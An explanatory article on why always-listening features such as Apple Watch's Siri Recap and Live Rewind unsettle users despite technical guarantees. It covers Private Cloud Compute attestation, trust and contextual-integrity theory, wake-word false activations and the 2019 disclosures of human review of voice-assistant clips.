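# Why always-listening features erode user trust even when their technical guarantees hold, and how companies respond

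## What always-listening features do, and what it means to trust them

An always-listening feature processes sound from the microphone of a watch, phone, speaker or similar device continuously, or for hours at a stretch, without anyone pressing a button each time. The most familiar kind waits for a spoken command. Newer kinds write notes on conversations near the device. Companies that sell these features publish limits on what happens to the sound, and some build the limits into the hardware, yet many people remain uneasy.

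In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, the journalist Joseph Cox (2026) describes chatting in a café in late November 2026 with a barista who had no idea that Cox's watch was listening. About ten minutes later, a summary of the chat appeared on the watch and on Cox's iPhone, including how the barista had got a video game for less than the usual price. The watch had also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, down to the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had been typing in a corner at the time and had not consciously heard any of it. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) reports that Apple began testing the feature, called Siri Recap, in a beta version of its watch software. On its support page, Apple says the watch makes no audio recording, so there is nothing to share, forward or hand over.

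Both accounts can be true, because the sound is gone but the summary remains. Cox's headline uses "record" for any capture of what people say, while Apple uses it only for stored sound. It helps to distinguish a recording, which is stored sound, from a transcript, which is a written version of the words, and a summary, which is a shorter account of what people said.

### What starts the capture, and what stays behind

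Always-listening features differ most in what triggers them and what data they leave behind. A voice assistant waits for a wake word, a phrase such as "Hey Siri". TechRadar explains in *Thanks to Siri Recaps your Apple Watch is always listening* that the microphone is always on, but the device logs only the interactions that begin with the phrase. The request itself is kept in some form. Apple, for example, keeps transcripts of what people ask Siri. This design depends on the device recognising the phrase correctly, and it sometimes detects a wake word that nobody spoke.

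Live Rewind, which runs on the same watches as Siri Recap, uses a different design that holds a few seconds of speech in case the wearer wants them back. According to the Apple privacy paper that the news site 9to5Mac quotes, new sound continuously replaces old sound in a small protected memory, so nothing accumulates. If the wearer double-presses the dial on the side of the watch, the last 15 seconds of speech appear as text, which soon disappears unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. As with a wake word, the wearer triggers the feature deliberately, but does so after the words have been spoken.

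Once the wearer turns on Siri Recap, it can summarise conversations throughout the day without being started for each one. The wearer can limit it to certain hours or places. A small AI model on the watch detects when people nearby are talking, and the summarising begins. Siri Recap produces a title, a short summary and some key points, which the wearer can read later and can set to delete automatically within a week. Axios, in *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, contrasts Apple's approach with the many AI transcription devices that record entire conversations.

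The trigger also affects who knows about the capture. Everyone in earshot can hear a wake word, and the watch chimes when someone uses Live Rewind, but the barista had no comparable cue.

### Where the speech goes

Captured speech is of little use until software transcribes or summarizes it, and where the software does so determines who could access the speech.

On-device processing means that the analysis runs on the user's own watch, phone or speaker. The company never receives the data, so it cannot read them or leak them from its servers. Outside researchers can also inspect both the hardware and the software, as Apple stresses in *Private Cloud Compute*, the design paper for its AI servers. But large language models demand more computing than is practical on a battery-powered device, as the security firm Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024). Keeping data on a device also doesn't protect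 them from others who gain access to the device. In 2024 Microsoft launched Recall, a feature that took snapshots of a computer's screen every few seconds, and promised that the snapshots would stay on the user's PC. Privacy International recounts in *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* that security experts still worried about malicious software, other people using the same machine, and someone forcing the owner to hand over access.

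Cloud processing moves the analysis to the company's servers, which can run much larger models but need readable data. End-to-end encryption can keep a message private because the company carrying it does not need to work on its contents, but a server has to process a conversation's contents to summarise it. There are ways to compute on encrypted data, but Trail of Bits judged that these did not yet scale to large models. Users of an ordinary cloud service therefore depend on the company's own account of what it does. Apple's paper lists several ways such an account can turn out false without bad intent. A software update might add routine logging that captures private data. A machine that spreads traffic across servers might save thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. An administrator making a backup during an outage might copy users' data. If the company says that it keeps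 no logs, researchers generally cannot check.

When Apple wrote that list, it had an alternative to promote, Private Cloud Compute. This is the leading example of protected cloud processing, in which the server still works on readable data but is designed to stop the company that runs it from seeing that data.

1. The user's device checks cryptographic evidence that particular servers are running software listed in a public log.
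2. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
3. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.
4. Apple's staff have no remote login with which to watch this happen, and Apple publishes the server software so that outsiders can examine it.

Trail of Bits called the design of Apple's Private Cloud Compute "exceptional". In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using different chips but keeping the same core requirements, and said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the part of the system that runs on mobile devices to evaluate its privacy, and opened interfaces that Apple had kept closed.

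The log and the missing remote login are parts of a technical guarantee, a limit on data use that hardware, software or cryptography enforces. A policy promise is a statement about how the company will behave. For example, Apple says in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* that Siri transcripts "are never sold to anyone". Apple may always keep that promise, but it has the transcripts, and only its own conduct and any legal restrictions prevent it from selling them.

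Companies can also withdraw privacy options. Amazon let some owners of its Echo speakers stop the devices from sending it data, but removed the option in 2025. It told the technology site Ars Technica that its new generative AI features relied on its cloud's processing power.

A technical guarantee can still depend partly on trusting the company. Apple writes and approves the software on its protected servers, and could in principle approve a version that protects users less. But users' devices will send data only to servers running publicly logged software, so such a change would leave a trace that outsiders could find. Promises can cover things that engineering does not, such as what a company does with data it has good reason to hold.

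### What trust consists of

The most useful account of trust here comes from workplace research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They traced it to three beliefs. Competence, which they called ability, is the belief that the other party can do what the task requires. Integrity is the belief that it follows principles the trusting person finds acceptable, including keeping its word. Benevolence is the belief that it wants to do that person good, apart from any profit motive.

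A person can have some of the three without the others. Mayer and his co-authors imagined a manager with great ability and a reputation for honesty but no particular attachment to a junior employee. The employee might well hesitate to confess a mistake to that manager.

Apple says that the watch encrypts the sound before sending it to the wearer's iPhone, and that only a protected part of the phone's chip decrypts it. If independent engineers took both devices apart and confirmed this, the wearer would have a strong reason to believe in Apple's competence, and some reason to believe in its integrity, since Apple did what it said. But the wearer would learn nothing about why Apple wants a watch to follow conversations all day, because a company could fit the same chip whether it cared about its customers' memories or only wanted them to buy a new watch.

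A technical guarantee may not produce trust at all. Mayer and colleagues argued that strong controls let people cooperate without trust, because the controls remove the risk that makes trust necessary. They also separated trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees won't confide in him. On this view, a guarantee is a substitute for trust, so people could be happy using the watch without trusting Apple any more than before.

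Research on online shopping suggests a link between the two. In *Trust in E-Commerce Vendors*, McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar classed data encryption as a "structural assurance", something that makes the setting feel safe, and kept it separate from beliefs about whether the seller is competent, honest or benevolent. They expected a feeling of safety to improve those beliefs too, but this was still a hypothesis, to be tested in a planned experiment with about 600 students. Both papers add that people differ in how ready they are to trust anyone, so the same guarantee may satisfy one buyer but not another.

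### Information that belongs to a setting

The barista's problem has little to do with Apple's character. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that protecting privacy means respecting the norms of the setting in which people share information. She uses the term "contextual integrity" for when information flows as those norms lead people to expect. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that some of the norms concern what is appropriate to reveal. A patient, for example, tells a doctor about a physical condition but has no reason to mention a salary. Other norms concern distribution, or where the information may go next. A short statement of the theory on the arts festival Ars Electronica's website also lists people's roles and the principles on which they pass information along.

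Such norms can be quite specific. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), Glenn Fleishman describes the signs at his gym. Members may film their own routines for themselves or a coach if they keep other people out of the shot, but they may not live-stream. The camera and the room are the same in both cases, and the rule depends on who will see the footage and who else is in it.

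The barista and the customers were talking across a café counter, on the ordinary understanding that most of what they said would soon be forgotten. Apple compares Siri Recap's summaries to notes a person might jot down after a conversation. That comparison is fair enough for Cox's own chat but not for the other customers' conversations, because people don't take notes on conversations they did not hear. The public setting doesn't settle the matter either, even though anyone might have overheard. Zimmer reads the theory as saying that being in public does not mean that "anything goes" with a person's information.

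### Three different problems with a guarantee

When people distrust a feature that comes with a technical guarantee, it matters a great deal which of three things has gone wrong.

**The guarantee failed.** For example, audio that should have been discarded turns up on a server, or a supposedly sealed system proves to have a way in. Both the evidence and the repair are technical. Cox's experience was not a failure of this kind, since Apple had announced that the watch would produce summaries. Apple says it designed Siri Recap to favour conversations in which the wearer takes part, and that design fell short in the café. But this was an aim for the software, and Apple never presented it as a limit that the hardware enforces.

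People did not believe the guarantee, even though it held. The blog post *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) accuses Apple of "slicing the baloney pretty thin" for claiming that the watch records no audio. The suspicion is understandable, because a watch that can show the last 15 seconds of speech must hold those seconds somewhere. A reader who counts any temporary copy as a recording will find Apple's wording slippery even if every chip works as described. Privacy International often hears from people who see an advert for something they have just mentioned to a friend and wonder whether their devices are listening. It wants regular audits by users and outside parties so that people do not have to wonder.

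In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, Fortuna (2026), who extracts evidence from Apple devices for a living, respects the engineering but remains sceptical about "the part of the problem that no chip design can fix". In the café example, Apple's guarantee held, but it covered only the sound of the barista's voice, and the substance of what he said still reached a stranger's phone. Better proof that the sound is gone would not help him; only a change in what the product does, or in how people use it, could.

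A complaint alone rarely shows which of the three problems lies behind it. "I don't want that thing listening to me" could come from any of them. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what people think happens to their speech and whether they would still object if they believed the company's account.

### Concern is not the same as lost trust

Press coverage of the new watches has been sharply critical. Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, writes that they can record every nearby conversation, using "record" as broadly as Cox does, and says that public sentiment has soured on AI and on Meta's camera glasses. Articles like this are good evidence that some people object, and they often identify the objection precisely. They cannot show that trust in always-listening features has fallen, because they contain no measure of earlier trust.

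The same goes for a survey run only once. It measures the share of people who are worried at one moment, and some of them may never have trusted such devices. If a survey found six in ten people worried about listening watches in December, seven in ten could have been worried in June. Showing a decline in trust requires asking comparable people the same question at two or more times. Attributing that decline to a particular feature requires further evidence, such as a comparison with people who never encountered it, because opinion of AI or of technology companies in general may also be changing.

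## How Apple Watch protects the speech it hears

Siri Recap and Live Rewind were still in testing at the start of December 2026. Jason Snell (2026) reported in *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* their first appearance on 3 November, in a developer version of the watch software. On 2 December, Cox described Apple as "about to launch" them. They run only on the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4, paired with an iPhone 16 or later. Apple plans to launch them first in English and outside the European Union. It does not offer the features in China or to anyone under 18.

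Apple has published a support page and an 11-page privacy overview that describe how these features handle speech. Fortuna gives Apple credit for this, since most makers of AI wearables publish much less. The documents are detailed enough to trace a single sentence from speech to written summary.

### One sentence through Siri Recap

Suppose a friend tells the wearer, "So, um, I think Maria is actually going to take that hospital job in Leeds, you know, the one that starts in March." The most important part of the watch and the phone here is the Secure Exclave, a compartment in the chip that processes sensor data separately from everything else. The operating system, the apps and the wearer cannot access its contents, and Apple says it has no access either. The table shows the path the friend's sentence takes, according to Apple and Fortuna.

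| Place | What exists there | Who can read it | When it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, speech detector | Passing sound | Nobody | At once; the detector keeps nothing |
| Watch, Secure Exclave | A short stretch of sound | Nobody | New sound overwrites it |
| Link from watch to phone | Encrypted sound | Only the phone's Secure Exclave | On arrival, when the phone decrypts it |
| iPhone, Secure Exclave | Sound, then a transcript, then a condensed text | Nobody | Immediately after processing |
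| Private Cloud Compute | Condensed text, some context, the new summary | The server's software, but no person | When the server returns the summary |
| Wearer's devices and iCloud | Summary | The wearer, and anyone who can unlock the devices | Within seven days if the wearer sets it to, or never if the wearer saves it |

In the first stage, the watch runs a speech-detecting model that "simply detects whether a conversation has started", according to Apple's overview, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work*. This stage produces no transcript. The friend's voice enters the protected buffer only after the model detects a conversation.

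The sound leaves the watch in encrypted form and travels between the two Secure Exclaves over what Fortuna describes as a dedicated channel on top of Bluetooth. Anyone who intercepted the radio signal would get scrambled data. Apple's heading "Raw audio is never accessible" means that nobody can get at the sound in readable form, even though it leaves the watch. According to Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026), the encryption keys are specific to each device and change over time, so a lost device should not be a security problem.

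Speech recognition on the phone turns the sound into text, so a full transcript of the friend's sentence exists for a moment. Apple's support page explains that the phone transcribes the speech, but it also says that Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript". Both statements can be true only if "produce" refers to what the wearer receives at the end. The blog post *New Apple Watches have ears* concluded from Apple's product page that Siri Recap "does a summary, not a transcription". Axios was more accurate, reporting that Apple transcribes speech rather than storing audio.

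A language model on the phone then shortens the transcript to less than half its length. Apple says that this step removes filler words, repetition and anything that suggests the tone of the conversation, while keeping the topics. The friend's 23 words might become 8: "Maria taking hospital job in Leeds from March". This version keeps everything that Maria might have wanted to keep quiet, but drops the "um" and the "I think", so a guess becomes a statement. A real condensed text might keep the hedge, but Apple warns that summaries can omit important details or get them wrong. The wearer can't check a summary against the audio because, as TechSpot notes, users can retrieve only snippets or summaries.

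The phone encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, where a model writes the summary. Because the server has to work on readable text, Privacy Guides considers this "distinctly less secure than purely on-device processing".

The phone sends some context with the text. Fortuna lists what the device is playing, calendar entries and rough labels for places, such as "home" or "grocery store", but no precise GPS coordinates. Privacy Guides mentions the city, state and country. The phone may therefore send both the news about Maria's job and the fact that the wearer heard it at home.

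Snell reports that the filter for sensitive personal information also runs on Private Cloud Compute. If so, a card number read aloud could remain after the shortening and reach the server before any filter removes it. The server is supposed to delete everything, so this matters only if its protections fail. Even so, the filter would do more to limit what the wearer sees in the summary than what leaves the phone.

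The finished summary comes back encrypted, and the wearer can then read it. If the wearer uses iCloud with two-factor authentication and has set a passcode, the summary syncs to their other devices with end-to-end encryption, and Apple holds no key to it. Deleting the summary removes it from all synced devices. But if the wearer exports it to an app such as Notes, the exported copy is a separate document.

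### Where Live Rewind takes a different path

Live Rewind uses the same kind of protected buffer on the watch. Apple says the feature "only activates when you deliberately double-press the Digital Crown", the watch's dial. That is true of the text, but the buffer takes in sound all the time.

Snell explains that after the double-press, the watch sends the last 15 seconds of sound to the phone, which transcribes it and sends back the text. Both features therefore stop working if the paired iPhone is out of reach. No model condenses the text, so the wearer sees more or less what the friend said, including the "I think". The text disappears about 30 seconds after the watch's display dims.

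Up to this point no server has received anything. If the wearer asks Siri about the snippet or saves it, Apple sends the text to Private Cloud Compute. Asking Siri a question obviously involves further processing, but a wearer could reasonably assume that a saved snippet had never left their devices. Saved snippets go into the same app as the summaries and sync with the same encryption.

Live Rewind shows people's exact words but usually keeps them off servers. Siri Recap discards the wording but sends a server the substance of each conversation it summarises. Live Rewind is therefore less of a concern for someone who fears a data-centre breach, and Siri Recap for someone who fears being quoted by an acquaintance.

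### How a phone checks the server

Siri Recap can be no more private than the servers that write its summaries. The padlock in a web browser shows whose server a person has reached, but not what that server does with the data. Private Cloud Compute adds a check on the server's software, called attestation.

When a server starts up, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short code that changes if even one character of the program changes. The hardware signs the fingerprint with its own secret key. The user's phone verifies the signature, then looks for the fingerprint in the public log and sends nothing if it isn't there.

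This check lets a phone confirm that a server's software has been logged, but not that anyone has inspected it. People sometimes assume it confirms both. A 2024 summary on soc.mil, a US military website, describes Apple devices as connecting only to servers whose software "has been publicly inspected and logged". Researchers can obtain and study any version in the log, but a phone may send its first request before any of them has done so. If that version were harmful, the log would hold evidence of it, but this would not protect the conversations the server had already handled.

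Attestation is useful only if the software that passes the check protects users. Apple sets five requirements for that software, and four of these are familiar protections. "Stateless computation" means that the server keeps no copy of the user's data, and "enforceable guarantees" means that hardware and software enforce the limits. "No privileged runtime access" means that staff have no special access to the running server, and "verifiable transparency" means that outsiders can check the software.

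The remaining requirement, non-targetability, means that an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole. Without it, an attacker could take over a single server and steer one politician's conversations to it. Researchers who tested the other servers would find nothing wrong.

### What outsiders can inspect, and what they have to take on trust

Apple publishes the server programs for researchers as binaries, the compiled form that machines run. Experts can analyse them, although this takes more work than reading source code. Apple also offers research tools, and through its bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, it lets researchers work on live servers in a research mode.

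Ordinary users can also do a limited check themselves. In its general privacy information for its AI features, Apple describes a setting called Apple Intelligence Report, which lets people export a file of the requests that Private Cloud Compute has processed, including those that began on a watch. If the report treats Siri Recap like other watch requests, a wearer could compare a conversation with what the phone sent. This would not be an independent audit, since Apple's own software writes the report, but it could correct a mistaken idea of how much text leaves the phone.

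Independent researchers have examined Private Cloud Compute. Trail of Bits published a favourable assessment of the design in 2024, before Apple announced the watch features and before it moved any of the system to Google's data centres. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on users' devices. That software matters because the phone performs the attestation check, and if it skipped the check, the public log would not protect users.

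There is less evidence about the watch. Fortuna wrote a largely favourable assessment of the engineering before the beta came out, based on Apple's overview, and made the praise explicitly conditional on Apple's claims being true. Cox tested the beta by reading the summaries it generated. This method can show that the watch summarised a conversation it should have ignored, but not whether it deleted the sound.

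Fortuna suggests what a forensic test might look for. If the design works as Apple describes, an examiner who extracts every file from a phone should find no audio from Siri Recap, only the text that the user kept. Any such audio would refute Apple's claim. Finding none would be good evidence that the operating system never stored any, but it would reveal little about what happens inside the Secure Exclave, which the operating system can't inspect.

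Apple's statement that "independent security experts can verify this promise at any time" refers to Private Cloud Compute, whose servers receive only condensed text. On the same page, Apple makes no matching offer for the Secure Exclave, which handles the sound. Researchers can still study the chips by taking devices apart, and Apple would risk a great deal by lying about them. But wearers have to rely more on Apple's word to believe that the friend's voice is gone than to trust how the servers treat the text.

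### Apple's software on Google's machines

Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, so it must now protect data on machines that another company owns and maintains. It relies partly on confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's working memory so that whoever runs the machine cannot read it. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers. NVIDIA's confidential computing protects the graphics chips that run the AI model, and Intel's protects the main processors. Google's Titan chip provides the root of trust, the component that the other checks start from.

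Apple says it does not rely on these technologies alone. An attacker with privileged access to a machine can sometimes work out secrets from indirect traces, such as how long a calculation takes, even when the memory is encrypted. Ordinary confidential computing isolates the protected program from the software beneath it, which it treats as potentially hostile. Apple also applies the same rules on transparency and staff access to that underlying software, down to the firmware.

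Apple has also tried to guard against tampered hardware. It keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, and it can add entries but can't remove them undetected. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them to forge it.

Google Cloud (2026) says that the platform meets Apple's "rigorous security, confidentiality, and transparency goals", and NVIDIA presents its chips as part of the system's security architecture. These statements help establish who supplies what, but they are not independent confirmation, because both companies helped build the system and they sell the technology behind it.

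It is unclear whether any of this affects Siri Recap. Apple says the Google machines handle its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and AI agents that use other software. Turning a few lines of condensed text into a note seems easier. But Apple's support page names only Private Cloud Compute, which now covers both kinds of data centre, so someone who trusts Apple but not Google can't tell whose machines will process the text. Apple says this shouldn't matter because it keeps complete control of the software in both places and users' devices accept only versions it has approved. That control protects users from Google, but they still depend on Apple as much as before.

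### What "audio is not recorded" covers

Apple's best-known claim about these features is that "audio is not recorded or stored". This fits the design if it means that no one can play the sound back later. If a court demanded a recording of a friend's voice, neither Apple nor the wearer would have one to hand over.

A court that asked the wearer for notes of the conversation might do better. The summary is readable and could still contain Maria's name, her new job, the city and the month. For many purposes it would be as useful as the audio, and it is much quicker to search. It is weaker proof, though, because it may be wrong and the friend could plausibly deny having said what it reports, whereas a recording can show who spoke and in what tone.

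Apple's claim that it cannot access the data is similarly limited. End-to-end encryption keeps summaries from Apple and from anyone who breaks into its servers, but someone who gets into the device itself could still read them, which is the weakness critics saw in Microsoft's Recall. Privacy Guides warns that a week of summaries of all a person's conversations could reveal a lot to such an attacker. Before Siri Recap, the phone would have held no record of most of those conversations.

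The distinction between recording and processing may also matter less in law than in Apple's publicity. Privacy Forum's *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, a September 2026 mailing list post, notes that some US states, including California, require the consent of everyone in a conversation. Their laws usually cover eavesdropping as well as recording, so a watch that stores no sound might still count as eavesdropping. The post leaves this question open, and deleting the sound sooner would not settle it.

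### Limits that do not depend on an AI model's judgement

Apple presents its protections together, but some are technical guarantees and others are aims for how the software should behave. The guarantees do not depend on an AI model understanding what was said, so they should still hold when a model makes a mistake. If the speech recogniser transcribes "Leeds" as "leads", the Secure Exclave still prevents the phone's apps from accessing the audio. If a summary misses the point of the conversation, the server should still delete the text.

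Apple designed the summaries to leave out financial data, government identity numbers, passwords and some other personal details, but concedes in a footnote that automated filtering may not catch everything. The filter has to recognise a card number before it can remove it, and people read out numbers in many different ways. Condensing the transcript to under half its length also depends on the software working as Apple says it is designed to. Even when it does, this limits the number of words, not how revealing they are.

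Apple also aims to favour the wearer's own conversations, though the beta failed to do so in the café where Cox tested it. Accounts of how it tries to do this differ. Snell writes that the model on the watch detects whether the wearer is part of the conversation, but in the passage 9to5Mac quotes, Apple claims only that the model detects speech nearby. Elsewhere Apple says Siri Recap uses signals such as how long people speak and how intelligible they are to "prioritize" the wearer's conversations. That does not necessarily exclude other conversations, and a clear voice at the next table could score well on both signals.

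The treatment of speakers falls somewhere in between. Apple does not try to identify who is talking, or even label speakers as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B". This is a firmer limit than a filter because it doesn't rely on a software judgement that could be wrong. But it covers only voices, so the summary may include a name that someone says aloud. In the example, the summary would probably leave the friend who passed on the news unnamed but name Maria, who wasn't there.

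## How earlier voice assistants fell short of what users expected

The wake word, the most familiar limit on always-listening features, works only if a model detects it correctly. People who doubt Apple's account of how Siri Recap protects speech can point to years of false activations, in which devices detected a wake word that nobody had said, and to what Apple, Google and Amazon did with the resulting recordings.

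### How a device detects its wake word

In 2017 Apple published a technical account of how its devices detect "Hey Siri". The software cuts the sound into frames of about a hundredth of a second, each describing the mix of frequencies at that moment. It feeds about 20 frames at a time, or a fifth of a second, to a small neural network. The network estimates the probability that the sound belongs to each of about 20 classes, which cover the successive pieces of the phrase, silence, and all other speech.

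The pieces also have to come in the right order, so the software keeps a running score for each position in the phrase:

$$F_{i,t} = \max\{\,s_i + F_{i,t-1},\; m_{i-1} + F_{i-1,t-1}\,\} + q_{i,t}$$

Here $F_{i,t}$ is the score at time $t$ for having reached position $i$, and $q_{i,t}$ measures how well the current sound fits that position. The terms $s_i$ and $m_{i-1}$ are penalties for staying on one sound and for moving on from the one before, based on how long each sound usually lasts. The formula keeps the better of two explanations, that the speaker is still on the same sound or that they have just moved to it. When someone says "Hey Siri", the score for the last position peaks just after the phrase ends, and Siri starts if that score passes a threshold.

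The iPhone checked for its wake phrase twice. A small network ran all day on a low-power chip, and when it gave a sound a high score, the main processor woke and checked the same sound with a larger network. The Apple Watch's battery was too small for this, so the watch ran a single medium-sized network, and only when the wearer raised their wrist.

Sound that passed these checks went on to Apple's server. If the main speech recogniser there transcribed the phrase as something else, such as "Hey, seriously", the server could send a signal to cancel. In that design, the last safeguard against a false activation worked only on speech that had already left the device.

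Apple later moved the whole process onto devices with recent enough hardware. Like the 2017 design, the version in iOS 17, the 2023 iPhone software, compared the voice with samples the phone's owner had recorded. It also ran a final filter over everything the person said. If what sounded like the wake word was followed by "Let's go grab lunch", the person probably wasn't talking to the phone. But the same release also let people say just "Siri", which is shorter and harder to tell apart from ordinary speech.

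### Why fewer missed commands mean more false activations

Someone calling "Hey Siri" from across a kitchen with the tap running might get the same middling score as a television actor saying something similar. A threshold low enough to accept the first will also accept the second. For a given model, lowering the threshold therefore means fewer missed commands but more false activations. A better model can reduce both errors, but the company still has to choose a threshold.

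Apple's engineers added a second, lower threshold to make the choice less stark. If a score fell between the two, Siri stayed off but the detector became more sensitive for a few seconds, so that repeating the phrase would activate Siri. The choice of phrase also matters. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) notes that "Anne" would make a worse wake word than "Anastasia" because it sounds like "and".

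People notice at once when a speaker ignores them, but they may never notice that it captured four seconds of a conversation by mistake. A company that relied on complaints to set its activation threshold would probably set it too low.

In *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), Samsung researchers Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav measured a similar trade-off at a later stage, testing a filter that runs after the wake-word detector and tries to catch its mistakes. They used 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which human annotators had labelled 1,309 as unintended. The filter blocks an activation only if it is confident enough that the activation was unintended. The table gives results for the basic filter. All the genuine requests in the table had some complication, such as background noise or a cut-off word.

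| Confidence required to block | Unintended activations blocked | Genuine requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.3% | 21.0% |
| 0.90 | 25.4% | 10.9% |
| 0.95 | 2.8% | 0.2% |

At the strictest setting, the filter almost never annoys users but also catches almost no unintended activations. Adding a memory of how each user had reacted to earlier mistakes, for example by saying "stop" or "I didn't ask you", raised the share of unintended activations blocked at the middle setting to 40.7% and cut the share of genuine requests blocked to 6.5%. Both are real improvements, but nearly six in ten unintended activations still got through.

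The filter also works on a transcript, so the system has already turned the speech into text before the filter acts. The filter then suppresses the reply without telling the user. This is less irritating than an interruption, but it also removes the clue that the system had captured their speech.

### How often speakers activate by mistake

An error rate that seems tiny to one household can add up to a great many clips for a company. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a speaker makes one false activation per 100 hours of nearby talk, people talk near it for five hours a day, and 10 million such speakers are in use:

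0.01 per hour × 5 hours × 10,000,000 devices = 500,000 false activations a day

Each owner would have an unintended clip recorded about every 20 days. If company staff reviewed one clip in 500, they would hear 1,000 unintended clips every day. The problem could therefore reasonably seem rare to an owner but constant to a reviewer.

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) reports the most careful early experiment on how often smart speakers activate by mistake. The researchers played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, about a million words, to speakers running Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and Microsoft's Cortana, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They detected activations by filming the speakers' lights, examining network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, checking the companies' own logs of recordings. They discarded any activation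 that occurred close to the real wake word in the subtitles.

The paper's headline figure of 0.95 false activations an hour comes from the worst pairing of device and show, which was an older Echo Dot set to respond to "Echo" while *Riverdale* played. Over all the shows, the worst device was a Cortana speaker, with 54 distinct false activations in the two American rounds. That is between 0.2 and 0.4 per hour of playing time, depending on how many of them happened in both rounds. The two Echo Dots set to "Alexa" had considerably fewer false activations.

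Half of the false activations lasted no more than about four seconds, but on Apple's HomePod one in ten lasted ten seconds or longer, long enough for a sentence or two about somebody's health. Some triggers resembled the wake word, such as "pickle" for "Echo" or "they ... secretly" for "Hey Siri", but many did not. Most false activations did not recur reliably when the researchers replayed the same audio, so owners could not simply learn which words to avoid.

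Dubois and colleagues also found no evidence of secret wake words or deliberate eavesdropping, and the speakers' lights matched the companies' logs almost perfectly. In four cases a speaker lit up without a matching log entry, and in three of those the network traffic suggested that it had sent audio. Four cases are too few to suggest a hidden recording programme, but a user who checked the log would not have seen these activations.

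These results come from tests of new devices in an insulated cabinet in late 2019 and early 2020, using television dialogue, which is not quite like family conversation. They should not be taken as the error rate of a speaker sold today. The Samsung data are much newer, but they cannot provide that rate either, because Saraswat and colleagues do not report how many hours of speech produced their 1,309 unintended activations.

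A wake-word detector makes an estimate, and its makers never guaranteed that the estimate would always be right, so an ordinary false activation doesn't break a technical guarantee. Apple's engineers wrote that they wanted to measure rates as low as one false activation a week. The problem was that the wake word seemed to offer a simple rule, that nothing leaves the house until someone says it, while the software could only make that likely. Few owners had any way to learn how likely a false activation was.

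In 2017, a defect caused some early units of Google's Home Mini speaker to register touches that nobody had made. Dubois and colleagues cite the case as one of continuous transmission to Google's servers. Here a technical control did fail, and Google fixed it by disabling the touch function.

### The people who heard the clips

In 2019 journalists revealed that people were listening to recordings made when voice assistants were activated by mistake. Bloomberg reported in April that thousands of Amazon staff and contractors around the world listened to Alexa clips. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant clips from a contractor, and The Guardian published the account of a contractor who had reviewed Siri clips. The companies used these reviews to correct transcripts and judge whether the assistant had responded properly.

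| Assistant | What reviewers said they heard | What users had been told | What the company changed in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | A woman singing in the shower; what two workers took to be a sexual assault | Amazon used requests to train its systems, with no clear mention of human listeners | Amazon added a setting to opt out of human review |
| Google Assistant | Bedroom conversations, business calls, a woman in apparent distress | Google kept recordings to improve its speech technology, with no clear mention of human listeners | Google paused the reviews, then asked users to opt in again |
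| Siri | Medical consultations, apparent drug deals, couples having sex | Apple used some data to improve Siri, with no clear mention of human listeners | Apple suspended the reviews, then limited them to its own employees and to users who opted in |

The companies stressed how little their reviewers heard. Google said they listened to about 0.2% of clips, and Apple said under 1% of daily Siri requests. Those figures may well be accurate, but a small share of so many recordings is still a lot of private speech. VRT NWS counted 153 clips in its collection that Google Assistant should never have captured, because nobody had clearly given the wake command.

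Removing account names did not make the clips anonymous either. People say their own names and addresses, and VRT NWS tracked down several speakers, who recognised their own voices or those of relatives. Someone Google had authorised to hear the clips leaked them in breach of confidentiality, so encrypting them on the way to Google would not have prevented the leak.

The Guardian's source said the Apple Watch was a frequent source of accidental clips, some up to 30 seconds long. By then a wearer could start Siri without a wake word by raising the watch and speaking, so gesturing during a conversation could activate it by accident.

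The main problem with human review was that the companies had never told users about it. Nobody had broken into a server, and the companies could point to language in their terms about improving the service. A careful reader of Apple's technical article might have guessed that review was happening. In it, Apple mentions that it estimated false activations every week "by sampling from production data", though it does not say who or what judged the samples. But Apple wrote the article for people who know some machine learning, and most Siri users would never have come across it. Apple apologised in August 2019, admitting that it had not lived up to its ideals, and Google apologised in September for not making its use of data easy to understand.

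Apple's and Google's reforms made human review opt-in, whereas Amazon left it on unless people found the setting and turned it off. Apple also stopped keeping Siri audio by default, though it continued to keep computer-generated transcripts. These were all policy changes, so a user who declined human review still had to trust the company to respect that choice.

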